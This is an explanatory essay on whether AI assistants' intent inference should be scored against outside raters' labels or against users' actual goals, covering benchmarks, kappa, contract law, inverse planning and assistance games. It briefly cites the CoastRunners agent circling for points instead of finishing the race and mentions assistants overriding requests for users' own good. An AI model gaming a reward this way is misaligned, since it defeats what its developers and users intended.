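# Whether matching human judgments of intent is the right target for evaluating AI assistants

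## What it means to score an assistant on reading intent

An AI assistant is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. People seldom put everything they want into a request. Someone who uploads a document and writes "Can you clean up this report?" might want the spelling corrected or the whole text rewritten, and the assistant has to choose one or ask. The user's intent is what the user wants the request to bring about, from the immediate task to the purpose behind it. Intent inference means working out that intent from the user's words, behaviour and context.

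To test how well an assistant infers what users mean, developers need a reference answer to compare with its inference. This answer is harder to choose for intent than for arithmetic, because the intent is in the user's head and may be only half-formed. Developers commonly show the request to other people and ask what they think the user meant. The assistant then scores well if its interpretation matches theirs. Developers can instead ask the user, or check whether the user got what they wanted. These methods can produce different scores for the same assistant, so the choice of method affects which assistants look good and what developers train the next ones to do.

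### Levels of intent

An assistant can be right about what a user wants at one level and wrong at another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) listed six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values. For everyday requests, the four levels that matter most are the literal instruction, the immediate goal, the wider purpose and the user's interests.

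The literal instruction is only the wording. Gabriel illustrates the danger of following it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In a modern example, a software agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race.

A user who asks an assistant to "clean up" a report has an immediate goal, say a copy without spelling mistakes, and a wider purpose, perhaps getting a manager to approve the report on Friday. Gabriel's "expressed intentions" can include both. In a footnote, he borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions belong to larger plans and are typically partial, with details that people fill in later. This matters for scoring because the user may not yet have decided how much rewriting is too much. *Goals as a Representational Layer for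 Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes goals at work as hierarchical, partly unspoken and liable to change as the work goes on. In one of its examples, a request to summarise a report may call for a different format depending on whether the user is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project.

A user's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. Gabriel argues that interests matter because people form intentions based on false information, and some of what they intend is harmful to themselves or others. But interests fall outside intent as defined above, so an assistant that overrides a request for the user's own good has not done what the user meant, even if it has served the user well.

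Revealed and informed preferences are better seen as ways of estimating what someone wants than as further levels. Gabriel points out that many different goals fit the same behaviour, so a user who accepts a rewritten report without complaint may have wanted the rewrite or may have run out of time to object. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (scaled down to fit what people expect to get). Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but somebody has to decide what the correction should be.

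Developers now build similar distinctions into the documents they use to shape their models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and they name five things a model should attend to when someone gives it a task:

- Immediate desires are the outcomes the person wants from this exchange, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed.
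- Final goals are the motives behind the request. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
- Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language. The user might not mention these even if asked about their final goals.
- Autonomy is the user's right to decide matters within their own purview. The model may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then fix it that way.
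- Wellbeing is the user's long-term flourishing, which the model should weigh without being paternalistic.

The essay example is close to the report request, and it supports the lighter reading. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Like Anthropic, OpenAI addresses intent in its guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised that guidance around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent.

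### Three reference answers

The most familiar reference answer is a label from an outside rater, someone other than the user who judges what the user meant. The assistant's score is then its human agreement, meaning how often its inference matches the raters' judgments. In *Mind the Gap*, a typical case from customer service at Amazon, Zhang and Yu (2025) trained a model on about 13,000 opening messages from chats between customers and human agents, each with one label from a fixed list of intents. They deliberately left out the follow-up messages, in which a customer might have clarified the request. They then tested the model on 1,357 messages that customers had sent to chatbots, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the label, which they call the "ground truth". Zhang and Yu report that a more varied set of training messages raised accuracy, measured as matches with these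 labels, by 2.9% in relative terms. The change may well have helped customers too, but they did not measure that.

A second possibility is the user's own report of what they meant, wanted or thought. Only the user has direct access to the intent, and they can describe their wider purpose as well as the immediate task. Their report can also be incomplete, since they may not mention background desiderata.

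Goal achievement measures whether, or how far, the assistant's action brought about what the user wanted, regardless of what anyone says about the request. For the report, that might mean checking whether the manager approved it. The score depends on more than inferring intent, because an assistant can correctly infer that the user wants the typos fixed and then miss half of them, or misread the request and produce something that happens to please the manager.

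### Agreement between raters

A single rater may slip or read a message oddly, so researchers often have two or more people label the same messages and report how far they agree. Percent agreement is the share of messages that received the same label from both. The trouble with it is that raters will sometimes agree by luck, and will do so more often when one label is much commoner than the rest. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes the luck out:

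κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement raters could achieve beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that they did achieve. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters read 100 messages to an online shop and label each one "refund" or "exchange". Each rater uses "refund" 60 times and "exchange" 40 times, and they agree on 70 messages.

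| | Rater B: refund | Rater B: exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: refund | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater A: exchange | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the two had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, both would have said "refund" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the messages and "exchange" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375. Although they agreed on seven messages in ten, their agreement beyond chance was a little over a third of the maximum possible. The correction grows as the labels become more lopsided. Two raters who each said "refund" 90 times in 100, at random, would agree on about 82 messages and have a kappa of about 0.

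### Reliability and validity

Kappa measures reliability, which is whether raters give the same answer. It is calculated only from the raters' answers, so it doesn't measure validity, which is whether the answer is right. In this case, that means whether the customer wanted a refund.

Agreement between raters reveals little about their accuracy. If every customer wanted either a refund or an exchange, then exactly one rater is right on each of the 30 messages where they split. On each of the 70 where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if they are wrong on all 70, to 85%, if they are right on all 70. Disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be on average, but even two raters with a kappa of 1 could be wrong about every customer. Adding raters helps with independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but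 not with systematic bias, an error that many raters share.

The report request can illustrate such a bias, with invented numbers. Of 100 users who write "Can you clean up this report?", 60 want the typos fixed and 40 want a rewrite. Outside raters see only the message, and 80% of them read it as a request for a rewrite, so the majority label is "rewrite" for all 100 users. Now suppose there are two crude models, each with one fixed answer that it gives every user.

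| Model's answer | Matches the majority label | Right for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always "rewrite" | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Always "fix typos" | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A developer who chose between them by human agreement would pick the one that scores perfectly but is wrong for most users. Using the raters' majority label is slightly worse than using a single rater's judgment. The majority label is right for 40 users, while a rater picked at random is right for 44 on average (80% of the 40 who want a rewrite and 20% of the 60 who do not).

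Kappa can reveal this problem, but adding easier messages can hide it. Two raters picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). That is also the chance rate for people who use the two labels in a ratio of 80 to 20, so kappa is 0, as it should be when the messages are identical and the raters have no way to tell them apart. But real test sets are mixed. Adding 100 messages that say "Translate this report into French", which every rater labels correctly, raises overall agreement to 84% against a chance rate of 42%. Kappa is then about 0.72, even though the same 60 users still have the wrong label.

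The example shows only that the two kinds of score can differ. Evidence is needed to establish how often real raters favor the wrong reading. A better model would use the document or earlier messages to distinguish some of the 60 from some of the 40. The table also counts both mistakes equally, although an unwanted rewrite may be worse for the user than a missed one, and it allows only one answer where a model might assign probabilities to both readings. The biggest simplification is that the 60 and the 40 were invented for the example. With real users, an evaluator has to find out what they wanted, and every method of doing so is subject to error.

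### A benchmark made of existing labels

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) is probably the broadest current test of intent understanding, drawing on 49 existing datasets in 12 domains. A little over half of the test cases concern daily life, such as banking queries and flight bookings. Others concern why a scientist cites a paper, or what the writer of an abusive post is trying to do. Yin and colleagues expanded about 2,000 terse labels into full statements and turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. They score answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of the correct options it chose. The benchmark has a training set of 262,759 items, a main test of 12,909 (the All Set) and a hard subset of 470 (the Gem Set).

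The evaluation covered 20 models that were current in the spring of 2026. On the All Set, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 57.3% and GPT-5.4 50.7%, compared with an estimated human score of 81.1%. On the Gem Set, no model reached 25%, and 17 of the 20 did worse than random guessing, which would score 15.2%.

The Gem Set scores exaggerate how far models diverge from the labels, so the All Set scores are a better guide. Yin and colleagues built the Gem Set from items that all 11 of their open models had failed on a first run, and those 11 models make up most of the 17 that scored below chance on it. This method selects hard questions, but it would also select items that are mislabeled or whose wording supports a second reading, since good models would "fail" those too.

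The benchmark's list of sources shows that its labels were produced in different ways. Many came from outside raters. For the SNIPS voice-assistant data, one person labelled each item and at least two of three others had to confirm it. For IntentionQA, which covers shopping, three people voted and the majority won. In other datasets, the intent was set before the text was written. The DSTC8-SGD dialogues, for example, began as outlines that crowd workers then paraphrased. These labels accurately record the intent a researcher assigned, but the writer didn't actually want the flight or the restaurant table. Six datasets, which supply 16% of the test cases, are synthetic. URS appears to come closest to users' own accounts. It drew on feedback from 712 participants and supplies 468 test cases, under 4% of the total. The list doesn't mention any check on whether users reached their goals.

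The 81.1% for humans needs similar care. Few people took this test or anything like it. For datasets with human labels, Yin and colleagues used agreement between the original annotators as a stand-in for human performance, but agreement measures reliability rather than accuracy. Twenty-nine of the 49 datasets had no agreement figure. The 81.1% is the average over the other 20, weighted by size, and covers 5,125 of the 12,909 test cases. It also mixes scales, treating percent agreement, kappa and related statistics as if they were all F1 scores. By this method, the two raters from the online shop would count as 70% or 37.5%, depending on which statistic their employer published. The Empathetic dataset counts as 100% because only one expert labelled it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is neither a perfect substitute for testing people directly nor an upper bound on performance.

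They also showed that training on the labels raises the score. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, went from 38.1% to 70.5% on the All Set after training, well past every larger model they had tested. A further experiment suggests that much of the gain depended on training with data from the same domain as the questions. When Yin and colleagues left the daily-life datasets out of the training, the model's score on daily-life questions rose only from 50.3% to 55.1%, compared with 87.7% when those datasets were included. Transfer was much stronger in the "general" domain, where the model gained 24 points without training on any of that domain's data, so some of what it learned carries over to new material. The rest could be a real grasp of what people want in banking or travel, or it could be familiarity with how particular annotators and dataset designers divide up requests. Either would raise the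 score, because it measures how often the model matches their labels.

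## The case for matching human judges

A model does well on *IntentGrasp* by matching labels from people other than the users. There are reasons to value this match for its own sake, even though it may seem less important than giving users what they wanted. There are also reasons to use it when users' wishes are hard to determine.

### What a reasonable hearer would understand

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can you clean up this report?", gets a full rewrite, and complains that they only wanted the typos fixed. If nearly everyone would have read the message as a request for a rewrite, the assistant's developer can fairly respond that the user chose the words and could have added "just the typos". On this view, speakers are responsible for what a reasonable listener would understand, and a test should reward an assistant for understanding the same thing.

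The philosopher Paul Grice supplied part of the theory behind this view in *Meaning* (1957). He argued that someone who means something by an utterance intends to produce an effect in the listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. People can't seriously intend what they think impossible, so a speaker can only mean what they expect the listener to be able to recognise. A user who types "clean up this report" while privately hoping for a French translation hasn't asked for one. Grice added that listeners normally take people to mean what their words usually convey, and need a good reason to accept an unusual meaning.

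In Grice's account, though, meaning still depends on what the speaker intends. Some users want only the typos fixed, and a reader could recognise that intention, as a minority of raters did in the earlier example. Grice's account therefore doesn't support the majority's judgment about those users.

Courts interpreting contracts apply what lawyers call the objective theory, under which a person's words and conduct settle whether they agreed, whatever they were privately thinking. A well-known American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia decided in 1954. In December 1952, A. H. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell W. O. Lucy a farm of 471.6 acres for $50,000, then refused to sell and said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because Lucy had believed the offer was serious and had good reason to. The judges relied on "the outward expression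 of a person as manifesting his intention" and set aside any secret intention.

The English judge Colin Blackburn had stated a similar rule in *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), a dispute over a buyer who thought he was getting old oats and received new ones. *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* quotes his test, under which someone who acts so that "a reasonable man would believe that he was assenting" to the other side's terms must keep the bargain as if he had meant to agree.

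Private intention still counts in some areas of law. If one side makes a mistake that the other knows about or helped to cause, English courts may refuse to enforce the apparent bargain. Lawyers disagree about whether no contract ever existed or the court sets one aside. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of some hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. Earlier negotiations had been per piece, so the judge found that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, and the buyer lost. Criminal courts also often have to decide what a defendant actually intended.

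The hare skins example shows that the reasonable hearer has the same background knowledge as the real listener, including what the two sides said earlier. An assistant that saw the same user reject a rewrite last week is like the buyer who knew about the per-piece prices. Outside raters who see one message with no history lack that background, so their majority reading may differ from what a reasonable hearer in the assistant's place would understand.

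A deeper difficulty with borrowing from contract law is that the objective theory protects people who rely on what others say. Lucy relied on Zehmer's words when he hired an attorney to examine the title to the farm, and his brother took a half share in the purchase. An assistant loses nothing when a user explains that they only wanted the typos fixed, so holding the user to the wording protects no one. The court also decided who should bear the consequences of a misunderstanding, which is a separate question from what Zehmer had in mind.

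Part of the argument is right. Some assistants place orders and send emails, and the recipients do rely on those messages. Developers also need a fair way to decide when an assistant is at fault, since it makes little sense to blame one for missing a wish that no reader could have found in the request or its context. But an assistant can be blameless and still be of little use to most of its users, like the model that always chose a rewrite.

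### Human judgments as scientific data

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. To test whether a machine has a human-like theory of mind, a researcher should compare its judgments with the ones people actually make, including the mistaken ones.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means doing a task as accurately as people, from human-like performance, which also means sharing their doubts, disagreements and errors. They argue that many benchmarks claim to measure human-like performance without checking how people respond. To test this, they took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and theory of mind, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. Participants agreed with the benchmarks' single "correct"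 answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One of its items, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was labeled "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69.4 on average on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the tasks are subjective, so labels for other tasks may be more reliable. They propose scoring models against the whole distribution of human answers. A majority label hides minority answers, and even an average can mislead. For example, people see the Dress, a well-known photograph, in different colours. Pooling their answers makes it look as though everyone is unsure, when each person is quite certain of what they see.

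Ying and colleagues give no general answer to whether a machine should copy people's mistakes, but they limit their proposal to tests of human-likeness and say that copying errors may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer. Whether a joke is funny may depend entirely on what people think of it, but there is usually a fact about what a user wanted, even if outsiders are often uncertain about it and the user has left some details open. In the report example, a model that perfectly matched the distribution of raters would put the chance that a user wanted a rewrite at 80%, when 40% of the users did.

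In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of people and machines. They converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Their main measure was R², the squared correlation between the average human and average model answers, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. The best model scored 0.59 on text experiments, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample after a standard correction for sample size. The gap was wider on video experiments, at 0.43 compared with 0.92.

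Wu and colleagues doubt that models diverge from people because they are now better than people. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the model resembled people more in experiments where it did better relative to them. But 11 experiments is a small number, and Wu and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which people are close to optimal, which left the model little room to outdo them. The result may not hold where people often misjudge one another. A stronger finding is that the human data are stable. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

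### Matching answers and matching computations

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think this explains much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind. A model matches human behaviour if it infers the same mental state from an action as a person does, and it matches human computation if it uses the same process to infer it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a program that multiplies correctly by looking up every product in a stored table, without having learned to multiply. Each time it failed on a new pair of numbers, someone could add that pair to the table, which would improve its scores without changing its method.

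Researchers who say that a model "has" theory of mind could mean that it gives the answers humans give, that it also uses the human process, or that this process uses a theory of how minds cause actions to work backwards from actions to mental states. Each claim includes the one before. Hu and colleagues favour testing the process, because theory of mind covers too many situations to test them all. One way is to change the situation but keep the principle the same. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the shortcut is a hole in a barrier.

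Failures on harder tests can be difficult to interpret. Several older models said that a character who reads "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn would expect chocolate, even when the bag was transparent. This error could reflect a failure of theory of mind or a failure to connect transparency with seeing, and Hu and colleagues note that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind. Without human answers for comparison, researchers could easily blame the model for a difficulty in the test. So even researchers who care about the computation behind the answers need people's judgments, because they can study the human process only through the answers it produces.

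### Inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) show how people's answers can be evidence for the computation behind them. They proposed that people understand an action by assuming that the agent plans sensibly, then working backwards to the goal. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible destinations. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely it was that the dot was heading to each one.

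The model begins with planning. Each move costs the agent something (1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal one) until it reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes short routes. Real agents are not perfectly sensible, so the model makes cheaper moves more likely without making them certain:

P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the negative of the expected cost of taking it. The agent nearly always takes the best action when β is high and acts more randomly as β falls.

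The second step turns this around with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal after seeing the agent's actions:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal was before the agent moved. Suppose goals A and B were equally likely at first, and the agent walks around a wall even though a gap in it offers a shortcut to B. If agents heading for A would take this route 40% of the time and agents heading for B would take it 20% of the time (invented figures), A is now twice as likely as B.

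The third step is to compare the model with people. Baker and colleagues scaled each participant's ratings to add up to 1, averaged them, and looked for the model settings that best fitted the averages. They used cross-validation, testing each fitted model on data held back from the fitting, so that a more flexible model would not score better just because it had more settings to adjust. They tried three assumptions about goals: that a goal is fixed, that it can change along the way, or that the agent may have a subgoal, such as posting a letter on the way home. They also tried a simple heuristic, that the agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people predicted an agent's future route. The table gives the correlations with people's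 ratings.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Last-move heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal during the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal afterwards | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but the heuristic came within 0.01 of the best planning model in the first experiment, so a high correlation doesn't show how people make these judgments. The trials on which the theories disagree are better evidence. When an agent had gone around the gap and its latest moves pointed equally towards A and B, the heuristic gave the two about the same rating. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as expected if they were using the whole path. No single assumption about goals worked best for all three tasks in the table, so the results support inverse planning as a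 general approach more firmly than any particular version of it.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to beliefs. In a typical scene, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student wanted Mexican food most and thought a Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although no such truck appears. To reach the same conclusion, the model has to compute what the student could see at each point and how that changed the student's beliefs.

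Across 73 scenarios, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A heuristic that used only cues from the student's movements did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). The analysis left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, so it is weak evidence about how people interpret muddled behaviour.

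In the maze experiments, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum drew each path towards a destination they had chosen, so they could have scored the models on whether they named it. They scored the models against people's ratings instead, because they were studying the observers. A model that identified the destination with certainty from the first step would have fitted the ratings worse, since people were unsure at that stage. For an assistant, identifying a user's goal that early would be an advantage, provided it obtained the information properly.

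Most theory-of-mind tests also don't closely resemble an assistant's work. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) objects that these tests usually ask about characters in short, static stories and leave out the people who use the models. It cites a survey in which 12 of 21 papers made the model a passive observer and only three gave it an active part. A model may infer what a character believes and still respond badly to a user, whose next message depends on what the model does. Researchers could collect human judgments in live exchanges too, but *CogGym* does not yet support experiments in which each step depends on the previous response.

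### Foreseeing and checking an assistant

People can more easily supervise an assistant if it interprets their requests the way another person would. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that users can better predict a partner whose reasoning resembles their own, and can work with it using less mental effort. A user who expects "clean up" to produce a rewrite, but doesn't want one, can write "fix the typos only" instead. A reviewer can later tell whether the assistant's interpretation was natural. If the assistant acts on an interpretation that no reviewer would have reached, reviewers may be unable to tell whether it was unusually insightful or mistaken. An assistant limited to what outside readers could infer also has less reason to search for things that users kept to themselves.

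Ying and colleagues support the argument with earlier research on human–AI interaction, but their own study of nine benchmarks did not test it. A high score is also not enough for supervision, because users need to predict what the assistant will do with new requests. A model that has learned one set of labels may match people's judgments on the test but not on unfamiliar cases.

Reading requests as a human would is only one way to make an assistant predictable. An assistant could also state its plan before starting, such as "I'll correct the spelling and leave the wording alone," so that the user could stop it there. Such an assistant might draw on inferences no outside rater would make and still be easy to correct. This works less well for small decisions, since few users would want to approve every one. For those, a shared sense of what a request normally means saves a great deal of checking.

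### The cost of labels

Outside labels are also convenient. Raters can label old messages whose senders can no longer be reached, without knowing what the senders were thinking or what happened afterwards. The SocialIQA benchmark has 38,000 crowdsourced multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Once the labels exist, developers can use them to score any number of models. Wu and colleagues tested all 50 of their models against data that psychologists had mostly gathered for other purposes, and needed about an hour to convert each experiment.

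Good human data cost more than single labels. Ying and colleagues gathered about ten responses for each of their 270 items, and they acknowledge that this takes time and money. At that rate, SocialIQA would need about 380,000 responses. A large developer could still collect that many, and doing so may be easier than asking thousands of users afterward what they meant.

The saving from using outside judges is worthwhile only if their labels are close enough to what users wanted, which depends on how accurately people judge one another's intent. A developer can check this on a small sample by asking users what they wanted or finding out whether they reached their goals, and then use outside labels for the rest. But labels that are accurate for banking queries may be inaccurate for requests for personal advice, so the developer needs to check each new kind of request separately.

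### Agreement as a goal and as a substitute

Agreement with people is the goal only in the scientific argument, and only when the question is whether a model answers as people do. If the question is whether it reasons as people do, their answers are evidence about a process that nobody can observe directly. In the argument from public meaning, the goal is a reasonable hearer's understanding when someone has to decide whether an assistant was at fault, and raters' labels are a stand-in for that understanding. In the argument from oversight, the goal is an assistant that people can predict and correct. The argument from cost assumes some other goal, usually what the user wanted, and favors labels because they are easier to obtain. A developer who wants to know how well an assistant serves its users can therefore justify measuring agreement only as a substitute for measuring that directly.

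## The case for helping users reach their goals

People ask an assistant for help because they want a result, and a correct reading of their request is useful to them only if it leads to a better result. On this view, a test should score what the assistant's action does for the user. Suppose two assistants edit the same report, and one assumes it is for a manager while the other assumes it is for a client. If both fix the typos and leave the rest alone, the user gets the same document, so it hardly matters which assistant guessed right. But an assistant that mistakes which of two files the user meant could overwrite a week's work. Scoring against human labels of intent counts each mistake as one error, despite the difference in harm.

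Scoring by results can also credit a model for insight that raters lack. In the earlier example, it would have favoured the model that always fixed typos.

### Assistance games

The usual mathematical form of this position is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a person and a machine share a reward that depends on the person's goal, θ (theta), which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The machine always tries to maximise the person's reward, and it learns about θ because that helps. For example, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should bring them coffee, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

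Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. If it has to act now and will learn nothing more, the rule is simple:

best action = the action a with the highest Σ P(θ | evidence) × V(a, θ)

V(a, θ) is the value of action a to a user whose goal is θ, and the sum runs over all the goals the user might have. Inverse planning is one way to turn the evidence into probabilities. Regret measures how much the user loses because the assistant didn't know the goal:

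regret(a, θ) = V(best action for θ, θ) − V(a, θ)

Regret is zero whenever the assistant does as well as it would have done knowing θ, even if its belief about θ was mistaken.

A shared payoff also gives people a reason to make themselves understood. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. An observer who assumed that the person was making the most valuable items would misread this choice slightly. Someone who corrects the first paragraph of a report by hand before passing it to an assistant may be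 doing something similar.

### What mistakes cost

In practice, an unwanted rewrite is worse than a missed one, though the earlier report example counted them as equally bad. A user who wanted a rewrite and got proofreading can ask again, but a user who wanted proofreading and got a rewrite has to check every sentence or start over. Suppose a missed rewrite causes the user 2 units of trouble, an unwanted rewrite causes 6, and answering a question from the assistant causes 1. The right action causes none, so these figures are also regrets.

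| Action | Cost if the user wants typos fixed | Cost if the user wants a rewrite | Expected cost, users' true 60/40 split | Expected cost, raters' 20/80 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Rewrite | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The choice of reference answer changes what the assistant does. An assistant that has learned the true split should proofread without asking. One that has learned the raters' belief asks first, because it estimates that a rewrite is likely, but not likely enough to risk a penalty of 6.

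In this case the damage is small, because asking costs each user 1 instead of an average of 0.8. Asking protects users from an assistant's false beliefs as well as its uncertainty. If the assistant could not ask, the raters' belief would lead it to rewrite, at a true average cost of 3.6. The same would happen if the raters were a little more confident, because with these costs the assistant should ask when its probability for "rewrite" is between 50% and about 83%, and rewrite when it is higher.

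*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule that the assistant asks a question only if the improvement it expects from the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. Here a truthful answer would remove all of the expected loss, an improvement of 0.8 under the true split and 1.2 under the raters' belief. Only the second exceeds the penalty of 1. People may make a similar calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when even their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could do if fully informed.

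Users can also correct an assistant after it acts, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes such corrections in an assistance game. Suppose the assistant shows its rewrite as tracked changes that the user can reject, and this reduces the loss from an unwanted rewrite from 6 to 2. An assistant with the raters' belief would now expect an average loss of only 0.4 from rewriting, so it would rewrite instead of asking. The true average loss would be 1.2, which is worse than the 0.8 from proofreading. Reducing the loss from each mistake can therefore lead an assistant with a false belief to make more mistakes.

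These penalties are all invented, and real ones vary between users. A writer attached to their own phrasing might assign a penalty of 20 to an unwanted rewrite. To score an assistant by regret, an evaluator needs to know what each user wanted and how much the alternatives would have bothered them.

### Tests with assigned goals

Researchers can assign a user's goal instead of having to discover it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues did this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) to test CLIPS, a program that combines inverse planning with a language model. In their main test, a simulated person moves through a grid of locked doors towards one of four gems, then gives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. For each gem, CLIPS works out how two cooperating players would reach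 it, and uses the language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan is to give that instruction. It uses both the movements and the instruction to infer how likely each gem is to be the goal, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed the 30 problems to 100 people and collected 50 sets of judgments on each problem, so they could report accuracy about the true goal, the quality of the help and similarity to human raters side by side.

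| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was optimal | Correlation with average human goal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Same method, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Same method, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

CLIPS agreed closely with the human raters but chose better help than they did. It also gave the true goal a higher probability, though that lead is small enough to be chance, and its lead in choosing help is much clearer. A test that used the raters' answers as its reference could not have shown any model to be better than the raters. Even perfect inference would not give the true goal a probability of 1, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to tell the gems apart.

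CLIPS could sometimes help without determining the person's goal. In one problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, which is the safer choice while the goal is uncertain. However, the researchers deliberately wrote such ambiguities into the problems, and a simulated person with a known goal is easier to help than a real one.

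A program can consider four gems one at a time. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for that approach. The person can see the plan of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Both players gain a point when either one places or breaks a block correctly and lose a point when either does so incorrectly, so scoring requires no raters.

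A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses mostly lost points. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for moves that should do well. With a simulated builder, its assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with three helpers, in varying order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced player. The imitating assistant was trained on only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, so the comparison with it is weaker evidence than the comparison with building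 alone.

Participants were also impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

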